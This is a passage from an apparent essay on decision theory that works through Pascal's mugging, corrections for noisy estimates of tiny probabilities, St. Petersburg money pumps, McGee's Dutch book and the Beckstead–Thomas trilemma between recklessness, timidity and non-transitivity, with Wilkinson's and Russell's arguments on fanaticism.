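The plan does protect Pascal from one mugger who offers too little. After a high guess he should halve his estimate of an offer's value, so he should refuse anything that looks worth less than about 2 units. But the offer he originally gave up his wallet for looked worth 100, so he would still accept it after halving his estimate to 50.

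### Treating an estimate as evidence

Pascal objects that if he knows his guesses are worthless, he shouldn't let them move him. He should keep the credence he had before he saw the mugger, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. He generalizes this into a principle for handling higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one has judged other evidence. If the chance that a mugger is honest, given that Pascal estimates it at *p*, is *q*, then his credence should be *q*. A Pascal who follows this principle has already made the correction by the time he decides, so again he has no reason to plan to refuse an offer that will look good to him.

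Arnauld replies that the principle conflicts with their original rule, under which Pascal should respond to the mugger's actual appearance and not to his own opinion of it. He adds that Pascal might miscalculate *q*, just as he might miscalculate *p*. Pascal answers that he can leave a credence alone, and in the simple case he is surely right. But real people have some ability to judge strangers, so Pascal ought to adjust his credence somewhat when he sees a mugger, and he can easily adjust it too much or too little. He could correct for that error too, but each correction needs an estimate of its own reliability. Wherever he stops, a mugger can still name a payoff large enough to outweigh his doubts.

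### Errors of several orders of magnitude

Russell therefore tries a model in which Pascal's estimates are informative but rough. Pascal's errors follow a bell curve on a log-odds scale, where every tenfold change in a tiny probability is a step of nearly the same size, so he is about as likely to overestimate such a probability tenfold as to underestimate it tenfold.

This inflates estimates of expected utility, even though it sounds unbiased. Suppose the right figure is 10⁻¹⁵ and Pascal is equally likely to say 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁴. The average is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, almost four times too high, because the step up adds far more than the step down takes away. If the low and high guesses are each off by three orders of magnitude instead of one, the average is more than 300 times too high. Expected utility is proportional to probability, so it is overestimated by the same factor.

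What Pascal should do about a particular estimate depends also on what he thought before he met the mugger. In the model, his prior opinion about the right credence is a bell curve with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and his errors have a standard deviation of three. Russell's draft of August 2022 puts the middle of the prior at 10⁻¹⁶, but the corrections in the draft follow only if the middle is 10⁻²⁰. With 10⁻²⁰, Pascal begins about 95 percent confident that the right credence lies between 10⁻²⁴ and 10⁻¹⁶. If he then estimates it at 10ᵉ, the credence he should plan with is 10 to the power of:

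(9 × (−20) + 4 × *e*) / 13 + 3.19

The fraction is a weighted average of the prior and the estimate, with more weight on the prior because it is less spread out. The 3.19 allows for the uncertainty that remains. The results for four estimates are:

| Pascal's estimate | Credence to plan with | Correction | Smallest offer to accept, valued by his estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Cut about 5,400-fold | 5,400 units |
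| 10⁻¹² | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Cut about 224-fold | 224 units |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Raised about 2.6-fold | 0.4 units |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Raised about 1,540-fold | 0.0007 units |

If Pascal estimates 10⁻¹², he should now refuse an offer that looks worth 100 units, as Arnauld hoped, but accept one that looks worth 1,000. This result depends on the prior. With the prior's middle at 10⁻¹⁶, as printed, he should instead raise his estimate of 10⁻¹² about 2.6-fold and accept the offer of 100. Even with the lower prior, the model would not have let Pascal keep his wallet in the original story. His credence in the alley was 10⁻¹⁶, which the model raises, so the offer was worth about 260 units instead of 100.

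Arnauld concludes that people should expect to overestimate very small probabilities and should scale down the expected utilities that depend on them. The lopsided averages don't support this by themselves. Pascal knows his estimate but not the right credence, which could be several orders of magnitude above or below that estimate. The same lopsidedness then raises his credence, and it produces the 3.19 in the formula, which multiplies every estimate by about 1,540. An estimate of 10⁻¹² ends up lower only because the prior divides it by about 345,000. On these figures, Pascal should revise roughly nine in ten of his estimates upwards, even though his estimates are too high on average because a few of them are far too high.

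Arnauld's advice applies more strongly to people who choose among long shots for themselves. He imagines benevolent people of the twenty-first century who could pay for nets that prevent fevers, or for a speculative project that might help far more people. No mugger adjusts the payoff to their doubts. But they compare many projects and fund the one with the highest estimate, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains why that leads to disappointment even when every estimate is unbiased. If three projects are all worth nothing and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest of the three will average about 0.85. The usual remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior.

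### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which rates charities by how much good they do per dollar, had already applied this remedy to Pascal's mugging. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) illustrates it with a website that ranks beers. The site gives each beer ten imaginary reviews, all at the site's average of 3.66 stars, in addition to its real ones. A beer with a single five-star review therefore scores 3.78, and one with a hundred scores 4.88. Similarly, a donor should treat a claim about a charity as one noisy measurement and adjust it towards what past experience suggests. Karnofsky still wants to maximize expected value. He objects only to a way of estimating it, so his proposal changes an agent's beliefs and not its decision rule.

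For the mugging, Karnofsky assumes that experience gives a person a bell curve for the value of their actions, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then claims that an action is worth *X*, and the claim has a standard error of *s*. The adjusted value is:

*X* / (1 + *s*²)

Karnofsky supposes that a mugger's claim is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2*X*, and sets *s* equal to *X*. The adjusted value is then *X* / (*X*² + 1), or just under 1/*X*, and a mugger makes his offer worse by promising more. But this depends on how the error grows. If it stays fixed at 10, large claims shrink about a hundredfold and no further:

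| Claimed value | Adjusted value if the error equals the claim | Adjusted value if the error is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 9,901 |

With this prior, the adjusted value falls as claims get larger only if the error grows faster than the square root of the claim. That is a reasonable assumption for a charity estimate made by multiplying several guesses, since a bigger product usually has a bigger error. It fits a mugger less well, because Pascal is wondering whether he will get everything the man promised or nothing, not whether he will get half or twice as much. The philosopher Toby Ord made a related objection in a comment under the post. He accepted the adjustment for ordinary charities but thought that a bell curve, even one over logarithms, was the wrong distribution for the mugger. Karnofsky replied that it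 was a more reasonable approximation than Ord allowed, and that most of his own argument didn't depend on it.

If the promise is all or nothing, an adjusted value of 1/*X* amounts to a credence of about 1/*X*² that the mugger will keep it. This falls even faster than Yudkowsky's leverage penalty and needs at least as good a justification. The bell curve justifies it only for someone who already thinks enormous payoffs virtually impossible. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas, 2013) replies that this prior makes a value ten standard deviations from the mean about 10²² times less likely than the mean. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which funded the paper, had a stake in the argument because it sought donations for work on existential risks. Kaas quotes Carl Shulman's observation that vaccinating people in poor countries saves lives hundreds of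 times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. A bell curve gives results more than four standard deviations above the mean a probability of one in tens of thousands, so it can make successes that have already happened look almost impossible. Karnofsky answered that his prior concerns how much better one action is than others once all indirect effects are counted, and that it need not make any particular event nearly impossible.

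Kaas also proposes a test for anyone who thinks their prior is this low. The test uses a hypothetical coin that always lands heads if the enormous stakes are real and is otherwise fair. Most people would start to change their minds after a few dozen heads. Forty heads in a row multiply the odds by about a trillion, so anyone persuaded by forty heads must have started with a credence not far below one in a trillion.

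A prior over the logarithm of an action's value is less extreme, because a thousandfold difference between two actions is only a moderate distance on a log scale, but it also protects the agent less. Suppose a typical action has a value of 1, the natural logarithm of value has a standard deviation of 1, and the error in the logarithm of a claimed value has a standard deviation of 3. The agent then counts a claim of a trillion as about 25, a severe cut, but it counts a claim of a googol as about 16 billion.

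Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the prior probability of an impact of at least *X* falls faster than *X* rises. Both of these priors meet that condition, but with a fixed error, both still let the adjusted value grow without limit. To prevent this, the claim's credibility must also fall as *X* rises. Karnofsky did not recommend putting numbers into the formula, since he trusted his intuitive sense of what actions usually achieve more than any prior he could write down. That may be wise for donors, but an agent that calculates needs a reason to believe that claims become less reliable at the required rate. The formula can't provide that reason because it takes the rate as an input.

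### The limit of the correction

Russell's models contain no such link between the size of a promise and the chance that it is honest. Making Pascal a worse judge increases the discount on a high estimate, but only up to a limit. If his estimates were worthless, he would fall back on his average credence before meeting anyone, which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ on the corrected figures. That would cut an estimate of 10⁻¹² about 2,500-fold, and he would still hand his wallet to a mugger whose offer had looked worth 3,000 units.

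Pascal loses this protection if he becomes a better judge. If his errors were one order of magnitude instead of three, he would arrive at an estimate of 10⁻¹² less often, but when he did, he should cut it only about fivefold and accept the offer of 100 units that he would refuse with the larger errors. With no errors, he is back to the plain calculation. Arnauld had hoped that allowing for mistakes would free Pascal from sacrificing for incredibly small chances, but he concedes that it only changes how large the reward has to be. Even if his estimates were worthless, Pascal should accept any promise above about 2.5 quadrillion happy days, and the mugger in the alley had offered 1,000 quadrillion.

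## The St. Petersburg game: a certain loss for an agent with unbounded utility

Pascal can lose his wallet every night and still consider each bargain a good one, since only an observer with a different standard would say he is being fleeced. But if his utilities are unbounded, a trader can also lead him into losses by his own standard. The game that makes this possible is much older than the mugging: Nicolaus Bernoulli described it in a letter of 9 September 1713, according to the encyclopedia article *St. Petersburg paradox*.

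Someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails, and the number of flips determines the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* (1998) states the prizes in dollars, but the argument needs them in units of utility:

| First tails on flip | Chance | Prize | Chance × prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| *n* | 2⁻ⁿ | 2ⁿ | 1 |

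The expected utility of a ticket is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. The coin eventually lands tails with probability 1, so the prize itself is finite. The prize is also usually small. Three players in four get 4 units or less, and about one in 500 gets more than 1,000.

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) reaches the same ranking without using an infinite sum, the kind of calculation that gave no usable verdict in Pascal's Wager. It compares the full game with a shorter one that stops after *n* flips and pays nothing if tails has not come up by then. The shorter game has finitely many outcomes, and its expected utility is exactly *n*. The full game never pays less than the shorter one and sometimes pays more, so a ticket for it must be worth more than *n*, whatever *n* is. The agent therefore prefers the ticket to any finite payoff, including every prize the ticket could pay.

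### Swapping one ticket for another

Suppose the agent holds a ticket for a game that has already been played, but hasn't heard the result. A trader tells it the result and offers to replace the ticket with one for a fresh game, for a fee of 1 unit. If the old ticket won 16 units, the agent swaps, because even a game cut off after 18 flips is worth 18 units, or 17 after the fee. If the old ticket won a million units, the agent still swaps, because a game cut off after a million and two flips is worth more than that, even after the fee. The agent will pay the fee no matter what the result was, and it knows this before it hears the result.

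The agent can therefore foresee that it will end up with a new ticket minus 1 unit. Beforehand, it had no reason to prefer one game to another just like it, so it ranks this outcome below the ticket it already had. Every step of the calculation is correct. Better credences would not help, since the agent already knows the exact chances, and more computing power would give the same result.

The agent is certain to end up with a worse gamble but not certain to end up poorer, because the fresh ticket could pay 64 units where the old one paid 2. Russell and Isaacs give a version for agents that plan ahead, in which the loss is certain. The trader announces that he will come tomorrow with the result and the offer unless the agent pays him half a unit today to stay away. The agent foresees that a meeting would leave it with a fresh ticket minus 1 unit. It prefers its own ticket minus half a unit,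 so it pays. But it could have met the trader, heard the result and kept its ticket, which would have left it half a unit richer however the coin had landed. This is a certain loss by the agent's own standards, and it happens because the agent correctly predicts its own behaviour.

An agent that doesn't look ahead can lose just as surely. Russell and Isaacs imagine Lin, who values money without limit and holds a St. Petersburg ticket. A stranger offers her another ticket plus $100 in exchange for hers, so she spends $50 to travel to his house. When she arrives, she learns that his ticket won only $16. She values her own unresolved ticket at more than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused the trade whatever his ticket had won.

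The agent could resolve to keep its ticket, but when the time came to choose, it would have to turn down an option that its rule ranks higher. Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up on decision theory for every choice except the first.

They trace the problem to a violation of what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if you divide the possible outcomes into separate cases, possibly infinitely many, and would prefer B to A in every case, you should prefer B to A now. Lin would prefer the stranger's ticket if she learned the result of her own, whatever it was, and would prefer her own if she learned the result of his. She can't prefer each ticket to the other now, so she violates the principle.

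With "finitely many" in place of "infinitely many", this is essentially Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, one of the foundations of expected utility theory. Philosophers defend Savage's version partly by showing that people who violate it choose plans that are sure to turn out worse than another available plan, or pay to avoid information. Lin and the agent with the trader do these things. Someone who accepts expected utility theory *because* of such arguments therefore has nearly the same reason to reject unbounded utilities. This is a problem for Pascal, who trusted the theory and put no limit on his utilities, but less of one for people who never found these arguments persuasive.

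### McGee's bets

The ticket exchange involves at most two choices. The philosopher Vann McGee had earlier found a scheme that uses infinitely many, in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999). A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose whatever happens. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, retell McGee's version with a shady character named Ivan, who will toss a coin until it lands tails. Treating dollars as utility, the first four of his bets are:

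| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if it first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if it first comes on toss 1 | $9 if on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if it first comes on toss 2 | $21 if on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if it first comes on toss 3 | $45 if on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

The list continues forever, and every bet on it is favourable. But if the bettor takes them all, he always loses exactly $1. If tails first comes on toss 3, for example, he wins $21 on bet 3, loses $22 on bet 4, and the others are void. The net loss is the same whichever toss first lands tails, so Ivan can collect the dollar without tossing the coin.

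The expected gains in the last column add up to $2, yet the whole package is worth minus $1. Suppose someone takes only the first ten bets. He has a 99.8 percent chance of losing $1 and a one in 1,024 chance of winning $3,069, so on average he gains just under $2. Each further bet roughly doubles the big win and halves its chance. If he takes all the bets, there is no toss on which he could win, so he is certain to lose $1.

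This can't happen if utility is bounded. A commenter on the blog post *Trust in Bayes* explains that a bound on utility guarantees that the sum of the expectations equals the expectation of the sum. The utility of the prizes would eventually stop growing fast enough, and the bettor would turn down some later bet.

### Satan's apple and the power to bind oneself

Arntzenius and colleagues deny that McGee's bettor has to be irrational. If he chooses all his bets at once, his options are whole sets of bets, and he can see that taking all of them is worse than taking none. Taking the first ten is better than either. There is no best set, because he could always add one more bet, but he can pick a good one. He avoids the certain loss this way, but the answer requires accepting that an agent can't always judge a set of bets by judging each bet in it.

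The case is harder when the choices come one after another. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate it with an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces, and *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) adds numbers. The first piece is half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on, and each gives Eve utility equal to its fraction of the apple. Satan offers her the pieces faster and faster, so that she will have faced every offer after two minutes. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from the Garden of Eden, and she loses 10 units of utility.

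Eve considers the first piece. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled anyway and might as well have this one. If she is going to take finitely many, one more does no harm. She believes her choice now has no effect on her later choices, so she takes the piece. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she eats the whole apple. She gains 1 unit and loses 10, which leaves her 9 units worse off than if she had refused every piece.

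Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve, in this situation, is rationally required to get herself expelled. In their view, she lacks the ability to bind herself, that is, to commit irrevocably to a plan such as taking the first million pieces and no more. Announcing the plan isn't enough, because after a million pieces she would have a good reason to take the next. The commitment also has to be extremely reliable. If she had an independent chance of one in ten million of giving in at each later piece, she would almost certainly give in infinitely often.

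Meacham thinks this is too lenient on the decision rule. An Eve who can bind herself has extra options, so she faces a different problem, and her success there doesn't excuse the rule's bad results for an Eve who can't. Omniscience would help too, but nobody would excuse a rule's bad results because they only happen to agents who aren't omniscient. He also notes that, judged by causal expected utility, Eve would do better acting on a rule that takes only the first hundred pieces than acting on her own rule. But this doesn't show that she could follow the better rule and still choose the best option at every step, since she would have to refuse the hundred-and-first piece despite having every local reason to take it.

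The appeal to binding fits the ticket exchange less well, because that scheme does not need infinitely many choices. Arntzenius and colleagues give a similar example, in which two tickets have related values and, whatever one is worth, the other is worth more on average. If you learn that ticket A is worth $4, for instance, ticket B has a 3/7 chance of being worth $8 and a 4/7 chance of being worth $2, or about $4.57 on average. So you pay a cent to receive the difference B − A. Officials then erase your memory of A's value, tell you B's, and offer you A − B for another cent. You pay again, and the two differences cancel, leaving you two cents poorer. Two friends who share their winnings and sit in separate rooms can lose the same amount without any amnesia.

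Arntzenius and colleagues again say that each choice was rational and that the only problem was the agent's inability to bind herself to a plan. Russell and Isaacs reply that this defence doesn't depend on infinity. If an agent is beyond criticism whenever each choice is rational, then the ordinary money pump, in which an agent pays three fees to get back what she started with, may not show irrationality either. Russell and Isaacs accept the other defence for McGee's bets, where every plan is worse than some other plan. But Lin could have stayed at home, and no plan available to her was sure to do better.

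### Empty casinos and capped utilities

A more practical reply is that nobody could fund the game. A casino that owns about a billion units (2³⁰) can pay the full prize only if tails comes within 30 flips. If it pays out everything it has in longer games, a ticket is worth 31 units on average, and the swap no longer guarantees a loss. An agent that has won 32 units or more keeps its ticket, while one that has won 16 or less pays the fee to swap and raises its expected payoff.

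On this reply, the agent's safety depends on casinos having limited funds rather than on its decision rule. The reply also works only if the agent is certain that no casino has unlimited funds. If the agent assigns even a one-in-a-quadrillion probability to a backer with unlimited funds, the ticket's expected utility is still infinite, because a quadrillionth of infinity is infinite. And the trader who takes half a unit to stay away never has to produce a second ticket, as long as the agent believes he has one.

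A commenter on the post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* says more generally that unbounded utilities are tolerable as long as extremely good and bad events are sufficiently unlikely. The problem would then lie in the agent's credences, where intelligence might help. But under de Blanc's assumptions, an agent that considers every computable hypothesis can't assign these events low enough probabilities.

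The alternative is to put a ceiling on utility, which stops both the ticket exchange and McGee's bets, whatever the agent believes about casinos. A ceiling creates its own problems in choices about very large stakes. It also means accepting Alexander's main point, since a change in what the agent values would protect it, rather than knowing or calculating more.

A ceiling on utility doesn't stop every infinite scheme. One catches Eve even though her utilities stay between −10 and 1. Arntzenius and colleagues also describe the archangel Gabriel, who thinks that God will choose one of infinitely many planets, each with the same infinitesimal chance. For each planet *n*, Satan offers him a bet that wins him 1/2ⁿ dollars if God does not choose it and loses him $2 if God does. Gabriel takes every bet, wins less than $1 in total and loses $2. Pruss (2022) adapts Russell and Isaacs's argument to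 infinite lotteries of this kind, with prizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and finds that no price for a ticket is right even though no prize exceeds 1. Pruss's preferred way out is to deny that such lotteries are possible. Gabriel's trouble, unlike Lin's, comes from his credences, and he could avoid it by not spreading them evenly over infinitely many planets.

A ceiling isn't strictly necessary either. Russell and Isaacs prove that an agent can satisfy their principle while treating some outcomes as infinitely better than others. In their example, Maggie considers a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park. She compares two options by their chance of the aquarium and looks at the park only to break ties. No trader can lead her into a certain loss like Lin's, because her scale has a best outcome. But she is still vulnerable to tiny chances of enormous rewards. She would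 give up a certain trip to the park for one chance in a quadrillion of the aquarium, so a mugger could easily exploit her by promising her the aquarium.

Russell and Isaacs are not sure that their own principle is right. Arntzenius and colleagues imagined a Methuselah who says that, for any chance above zero, some number of extra years of life would make that chance worth more to him than a sure dollar. Russell and Isaacs agree that his preferences seem fine. But these preferences also let someone construct a St. Petersburg ticket that pays in years of life, and Methuselah would stake any finite lifespan to get it.

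## The deathbed tickets: why no rule avoids every bad result

The game that tempts Methuselah has infinitely many possible prizes, but a devil can cause similar trouble with tickets that each offer a single finite prize. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives this example. You are on your deathbed and there is no afterlife, but God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years, which works with probability 0.999. If a ticket fails, you die that night. The next swap is for 100 years at a probability of 0.999², and each later swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Within an hour, you have made 50,000 trades.

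| Trades | Years promised | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9 percent |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90 percent |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50 percent |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 in 10²² |

An agent that maximizes expected years of life accepts every trade, because each one multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. This isn't a money pump, since the agent ranks the last ticket above all the others. Most people would agree that each trade looks like an improvement, but would also say that the last ticket is much worse than the first. These judgments can't all be right if "better than" is transitive.

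### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas show that the conflict does not depend on the devil's particular numbers, or on years of life. Any ranking of gambles has at least one of these properties:

- It is reckless if, for any sure payoff and any probability above zero, some finite payoff is so large that having it with that probability is better than the sure payoff.
- It is timid if, however strictly one defines a "slight" drop in probability, there is some payoff and some slight drop in its probability that no finite increase in the payoff can outweigh.
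- It is non-transitive if it ranks A above B and B above C, but does not rank A above C.

An agent that always picks the option it ranks highest inherits the problem. The proof is short:

1. Start with any sure payoff, and suppose that the ranking is not timid. Then, on some definition of "slight", a large enough increase in a payoff always outweighs a slight drop in its probability.
2. So some larger payoff, at a slightly lower probability, is better than the sure one. A still larger payoff at a still lower probability is better than that, and so on.
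3. Finitely many slight drops take the probability from 1 to any figure above zero, such as 2 in 10²².
4. If the ranking is transitive, the gamble at the end is better than the sure payoff at the start. This holds for every sure payoff and every probability, so the ranking is reckless.

The third step works even though a series of ever smaller drops could approach one half, say, without ever passing it. Once the probability is close enough to one half, one slight drop reaches it and another goes below it.

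The proof doesn't use expected utility, so an agent can't avoid the result by weighing probabilities with a different formula. More intelligence wouldn't help either, because the agent already knows the exact probability that each ticket works, and comparing two tickets takes almost no computation. An agent that sees through the devil's plan can rank all 50,001 tickets before the first trade, but its ranking will still have one of the three properties. For example, it might resolve to stop after 100 trades, with a 90 percent chance of 10¹⁰⁰ years. To be sure of stopping there, it would have to turn down a 0.1 percent lower chance of *any* number of years, which is timid. A real person would doubt the devil's honesty, but this only replaces the stated probabilities with others.

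Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity, though they grant that their paradox might reasonably make someone more open to it. If the agent also prefers God's ticket to the last one, its preferences run in a circle, and the devil can use it as a money pump. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that intuitions against long shots, in full generality, conflict even with the weaker requirement that preferences contain no such circles. His argument also relies on a minimal dominance principle and the assumption that every outcome could be better or worse. Tarsney adds that turning this into even a weak positive argument for taking long shots requires more contentious premises.

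### The price of timidity

As Francis points out in a *Summary* of the paper, timidity is much harder to accept when the tickets save other people's lives than when they extend the holder's own. A person who stops after 100 trades for their own life may seem to make only a small mistake, since they already have enough years to look forward to.

Suppose a raffle has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid agent thinks a 9.9 percent chance would be no better, however many lives it saved. Beckstead and Thomas change the prize in small steps. After the first step, a winning draw has a 99 percent chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1 percent chance of saving 999. This is surely an improvement. Each further step multiplies the larger number by ten and takes one life from the smaller. After 1,000 steps, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves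 nobody. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it has to deny that one of the steps was an improvement, although each step gives up one life in an unlikely case for a tenfold gain in a case 99 times as likely.

Timidity also makes choices depend on places that the agent can't affect. Suppose someone in a distant galaxy is attempting a rescue that will save *n* lives with probability *p*. Our agent can attempt one of two rescues here. The long shot saves *n* lives with a minute probability *q*. The larger rescue saves *N* lives with probability *p*, where *N* is a trillion times *n* and *p* is more than a trillion times *q*. The outcomes line up as follows:

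| Lives saved | Probability *p* | Probability *q* | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the distant galaxy, whatever the agent does | *n* | 0 | 0 |
| In total, with the long shot here | *n* | *n* | 0 |
| In total, with the larger rescue here | *n* + *N* | 0 | 0 |

If nobody in the distant galaxy were attempting anything, the larger rescue would obviously be better. But by the totals in the table, the choice is between *n* lives with probability *p* + *q* and vastly more lives with the slightly lower probability *p*. In at least one such case, a timid agent must judge the larger rescue no better than the long shot, just because of a stranger's decision in another galaxy.

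### The price of recklessness

A reckless agent faces the St. Petersburg problem whether or not it maximizes expected utility. Suppose the agent never ranks one gamble below another when the first is sure to turn out at least as well. It must then rank some gambles above every prize they could yield.

A reckless agent also accepts Pascal's original Wager, without any multiplication by infinity. For any finite sure payoff and any tiny probability, the agent prefers that probability of some huge finite reward to the sure payoff. An infinite reward with the same probability is at least as good, so the agent prefers that to the sure payoff as well. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession. They imagine descendants of ours who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain, correctly, that nobody can create infinite value. These people can build an excellent finite utopia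 or keep researching ways to create infinite value. If they are infinity-obsessed, they will probably put nearly everything into the research. Each failure makes them more certain that the research is hopeless, but they continue as long as they are not completely certain.

For now, infinity obsession might change our choices less than this suggests, because whatever helps civilization survive probably also helps it find infinite value, if there is any to find. But it would still change our reasons. We would avoid smoking mainly for the chance of living until somebody discovers how to provide infinite value, and lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

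Being almost sure that recklessness is wrong may not keep an agent from it. Suppose the agent is unsure which theory of value is correct and treats this like any other uncertainty, by maximizing expected utility. Suppose that each theory does the same with its own utility function, and that when every theory ranks one option at least as high as another and some theory ranks it higher, the agent prefers it. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with every weight above zero:

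*u* = α₁*u*₁ + α₂*u*₂ + … + αₙ*u*ₙ

If one theory puts no ceiling on the value of some good, and the others agree that more of it is better, the sum has no ceiling either. The agent is then reckless unless it gives that theory a credence of exactly zero, which a well-informed agent is unlikely to do. In this case, knowledge and consistency make the agent more likely to give in to the mugger. The agent could avoid this by following only the theory it finds most credible, but then it would ignore its doubts about that theory.

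### Whether recklessness is a mistake

Since every option has bad results, perhaps the reckless one is correct. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues for recklessness, now usually called fanaticism. In Wilkinson's example, a donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One would buy bednets and certainly save one life from malaria. The other researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly lead nowhere, but it has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Expected value theory favours the research, and would still favour it if the number of lives were finite but large enough. Wilkinson wants to reach this verdict without assuming expected value theory.

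Many people find the verdict absurd. Wilkinson replies that people judge small probabilities badly. Jurors, for example, are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in a million. This is a good reason to distrust a gut feeling about one chance in 10²², but it also casts doubt on the feeling that each of the devil's trades is good. Wilkinson presents a version of the ticket argument and admits that having to reject one of the trades might seem a minor drawback.

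Another argument is about scale. Suppose an agent would not give up a certain rescue of 100 people for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number of people, however large. Would it give up a certain rescue of one person for such a chance?

Suppose the agent prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving some number *V* of people to saving one person for sure. If both numbers of people are multiplied by 100, it instead prefers saving 100 people for sure to a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 100 × *V*. Wilkinson finds this incoherent, because the two choices have the same structure and every life counts equally.

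If the agent would not give up even the smallest sure benefit for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a larger one, however large, it has a different problem. Between one in a trillion and certainty, there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no benefit at the lower probability is better than even the slightest benefit at the higher one. The agent would then have to measure its credences with impossible precision.

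The second result is hard to accept, but the first seems tolerable. An agent can count every life equally and still take fewer risks when more lives are at stake. Wilkinson answers that total value has no natural unit, so the values alone don't make one stake large and another small. But the agent could measure the stakes by counting lives. Wilkinson would call this an unmotivated addition to the theory of value, which is a weaker objection than incoherence.

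The argument Wilkinson finds most compelling concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still know little. Russell (2021) states it in general form in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. Suppose an agent thinks a tiny chance of saving *V* people is no better than saving one for sure, however large *V* is. Suppose it also counts the value of everything that happened in the Indus Valley, and is so unsure of that value that it considers both extremely good and extremely bad values possible.

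Saving one person brings the world up to a given total value only if it would otherwise have fallen short by one life or less. The gamble does so if it pays off and the world would otherwise have fallen short by at most *V*. If the uncertainty about the world's total is spread widely enough and *V* is large enough, the gamble gives the world a better chance of reaching each possible total. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and nearly all of them accept that it makes an option better.

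So the agent should take the gamble. But suppose it first spends years on archaeology and learns exactly how good life in the Indus Valley was. If it thinks a known, unchangeable past is irrelevant to its choice, then whatever it finds, it will go back to its original view that the gamble is no better, and it can predict this before it starts. If it lets the known past affect its choice, then what it should do today depends on how well life went in places like ancient Egypt.

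### Russell's reply

Russell finds the arguments from the distant galaxy and the Indus Valley unpersuasive. The distant galaxy seems irrelevant because of Separability, the general principle that if one gamble is better than another, it remains better when you add the same distant gamble to both. Separability conflicts with stochastic dominance if only the number of happy lives matters.

To see why, let W be a St. Petersburg lottery that pays in happy lives, and call the number it creates *w*. Two other lotteries, X and Y, use the same result together with the toss of a bonus coin:

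| | Bonus coin lands heads | Bonus coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | *w* | *w* |
| X | 1 | 2*w* − 1 |
| Y | 2*w* − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2*w* | 2*w* |

X creates 1, 3, 7, … lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, which is one fewer than W at the same odds. W is therefore better than X, and better than Y for the same reason. If one lottery is run here and another in a distant galaxy, Separability implies that two copies of W are better than W with X, which is better than X with Y. But X and Y together create 2*w* lives however the coins land, as two copies of W do, so X with Y can't be worse than two copies of W.

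The Indus Valley argument against opponents of fanaticism relies on another general principle, which Russell calls Negative Reflection. If one option would be no better than another whatever you learned about some question, then it is no better now. A fanatical agent also violates this principle. Fanaticism implies that some gambles are better than any of their own prizes. If two such gambles are independent and one is slightly more generous, the more generous one is better by stochastic dominance. But whatever prize it yields will be worse than the other gamble, as Lin found when she learned that the stranger's ticket had won $16.

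Narrower principles, limited to finitely many possibilities, avoid these contradictions. With some further assumptions, one of them implies fanaticism and another implies fanaticism about either gains or losses. But it is hard to explain why a distant galaxy should be irrelevant when it has finitely many possible outcomes and relevant when it has infinitely many. Agents with bounded utilities can keep both general principles, but they must accept that a galaxy can become so good that no further improvement there could make up for a large loss elsewhere. Russell considers all the remaining positions strange and does not choose between them. Wilkinson's claim that fanaticism is the least absurd option therefore looks too strong, but Russell's results don't show that any timid option is better.

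### Better odds for everyone

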